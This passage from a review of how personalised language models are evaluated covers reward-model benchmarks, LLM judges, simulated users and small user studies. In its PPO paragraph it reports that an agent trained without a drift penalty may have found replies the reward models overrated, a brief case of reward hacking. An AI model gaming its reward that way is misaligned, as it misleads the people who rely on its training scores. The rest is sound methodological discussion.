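The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the later score is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With only six models, a random ranking would reach at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues reply that each accuracy is measured on roughly a thousand pairs. That makes the individual accuracies reliable, but the correlation is still computed from six models. The model with the lowest benchmark accuracy was also the second most useful by both later measures, so the results don't support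 choosing a reward model by its benchmark score.

The PPO results show that reinforcement learning can magnify the differences between reward models. Training with two of the reward models lowered the agent's average score below the 0.136 it had before training. With InternLM2 20B as the reward model, the score fell below 0.01 in two subject areas but rose to 0.214 in the third. Ma and colleagues had set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero, so the agent may have found replies that the reward models overrated.

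Training with the best two reward models more than doubled the agent's score on people's personal criteria, although by default these models received no profile and applied the same standards to everyone. This is the general improvement from the cross-scoring table, measured here on personal criteria. To find a personal effect, Ma and colleagues would have needed to train agents on rewards that used each person's profile, then compare them with the agents trained without profiles and with agents trained on other people's profiles.

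### When the person concerned is the judge

All the scores so far come from a reward function, a reference text or a language model. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from a major 2025 conference on language technology and found that only two ran studies with real end users. Seventeen of the papers used language models as judges, and ten of those checked whether the judges were reliable.

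MyScholarQA writes literature reports for researchers. It infers a profile from papers the researcher selects, then suggests ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on evaluation methods. The researcher can correct the profile and choose among the suggestions before the system writes the report.

Balepur and colleagues first tested the system with simulated researchers and an LLM judge, as is usual. The judge saw each simulated researcher's profile and preferred the personalised suggestions to generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons. In an early trial with five real users, people liked about 60% of the suggestions of each kind. The trial was very small, and it counted single suggestions, whereas the judge compared whole sets. Still, a judge that reads a profile may favour suggestions that echo it, whether or not they are useful for the researcher's question.

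In the main study, 21 computer scientists each spent 90 minutes with the system, bringing five papers and three questions of their own. They were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, suggestions and changes to the reports. Balepur and colleagues used the complaints about the rest to identify nine common faults that their automatic measures had missed. Some profiles used the wrong technical terms for the person's field or treated a detail of one paper as a general interest. Some suggestions would have made a report too narrow, and some reports were too vague to be useful.

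They also tested whether LLM judges could have predicted these complaints. For each fault, they paired every output that a participant disliked with two that the same participant liked, and gave four judges the context the participant had seen, plus six worked examples. Always answering "liked" is right two times in three, and no judge did significantly better. A judge with some ability to predict complaints could still score no higher than that. For example, one that caught 60% of the disliked outputs and wrongly flagged 30% of the liked ones would also be right two times in three. Even so, nobody could have relied on these judges to find the faults.

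The 73% doesn't measure personal fit either, because participants did not rate reports written for other participants, and they had corrected their profiles and picked the suggestions themselves. The system also follows written instructions instead of a trained reward. The study is mainly useful for showing how much evaluators can miss when they don't ask the person.

Many studies that use human judges ask people other than the user. In *RLHI*'s human evaluation, recruits judged replies to strangers' conversations. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that an LLM judge agreed with the majority view of human annotators in 90% of cases. The annotators were nine computer science students who read the user's profile and made 419 judgements in total. This agreement shows that the judge interprets a profile much as other outsiders do, but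 they could all misjudge the user in the same way. Hong and colleagues found, using scrambled profiles, that a profile can sway a judge even when it describes the wrong person.

Agreement among language models is no safer as a guide. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), LLM judges agreed with one another on every personalised prompt in a small sample, while people agreed with one another 40% of the time and with the models 50% of the time. The researchers had picked prompts on which the models tended to agree, and they call the result inconclusive. They also say that outsiders find such prompts hard to judge because an annotator has to keep track of another person's requirements and apply preferences that the annotator may not share.

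Simulated users can also distort the conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from a benchmark for assistants that use software tools. The simulated users gave more information at the start, objected less when things went wrong and resembled one another more than people do. Many also gave more favourable ratings. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on shopping tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulators were also worse substitutes for some groups, particularly speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

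Neither study tested personalisation, but their findings suggest that simulated users could bias such a test in either direction. A simulated user who states their tastes at the start is easier to learn from than a real person, which would make personalisation look too effective. If simulated users are too alike, an agent trained for one will also suit the others, and the own-versus-other gap will be too small. Researchers therefore can't correct for simulation by subtracting a fixed amount.

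*PRISM-X* (2026) used a design that can show where such errors arise. Participants from PRISM talked to four models and ranked them, and GPT-4o then simulated each participant from their demographic details and their own account of their values. In one condition, it ranked the conversations the real person had held. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four models before ranking them. If GPT-4o's ranking of a person's own conversations differs from that person's ranking, it has mispredicted their preferences. Any further disagreement in the second condition comes from the different conversations it holds.

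In a direct test of personal fit, people would ask new questions of their own and compare replies from their own agent, a shared agent and another person's agent, without knowing which is which. If people prefer their own agent's reply to the other person's agent's reply 55% of the time, a study needs about 780 comparisons between those two agents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or 20 each from 39 people. It would actually need more, because one person's judgements resemble one another.
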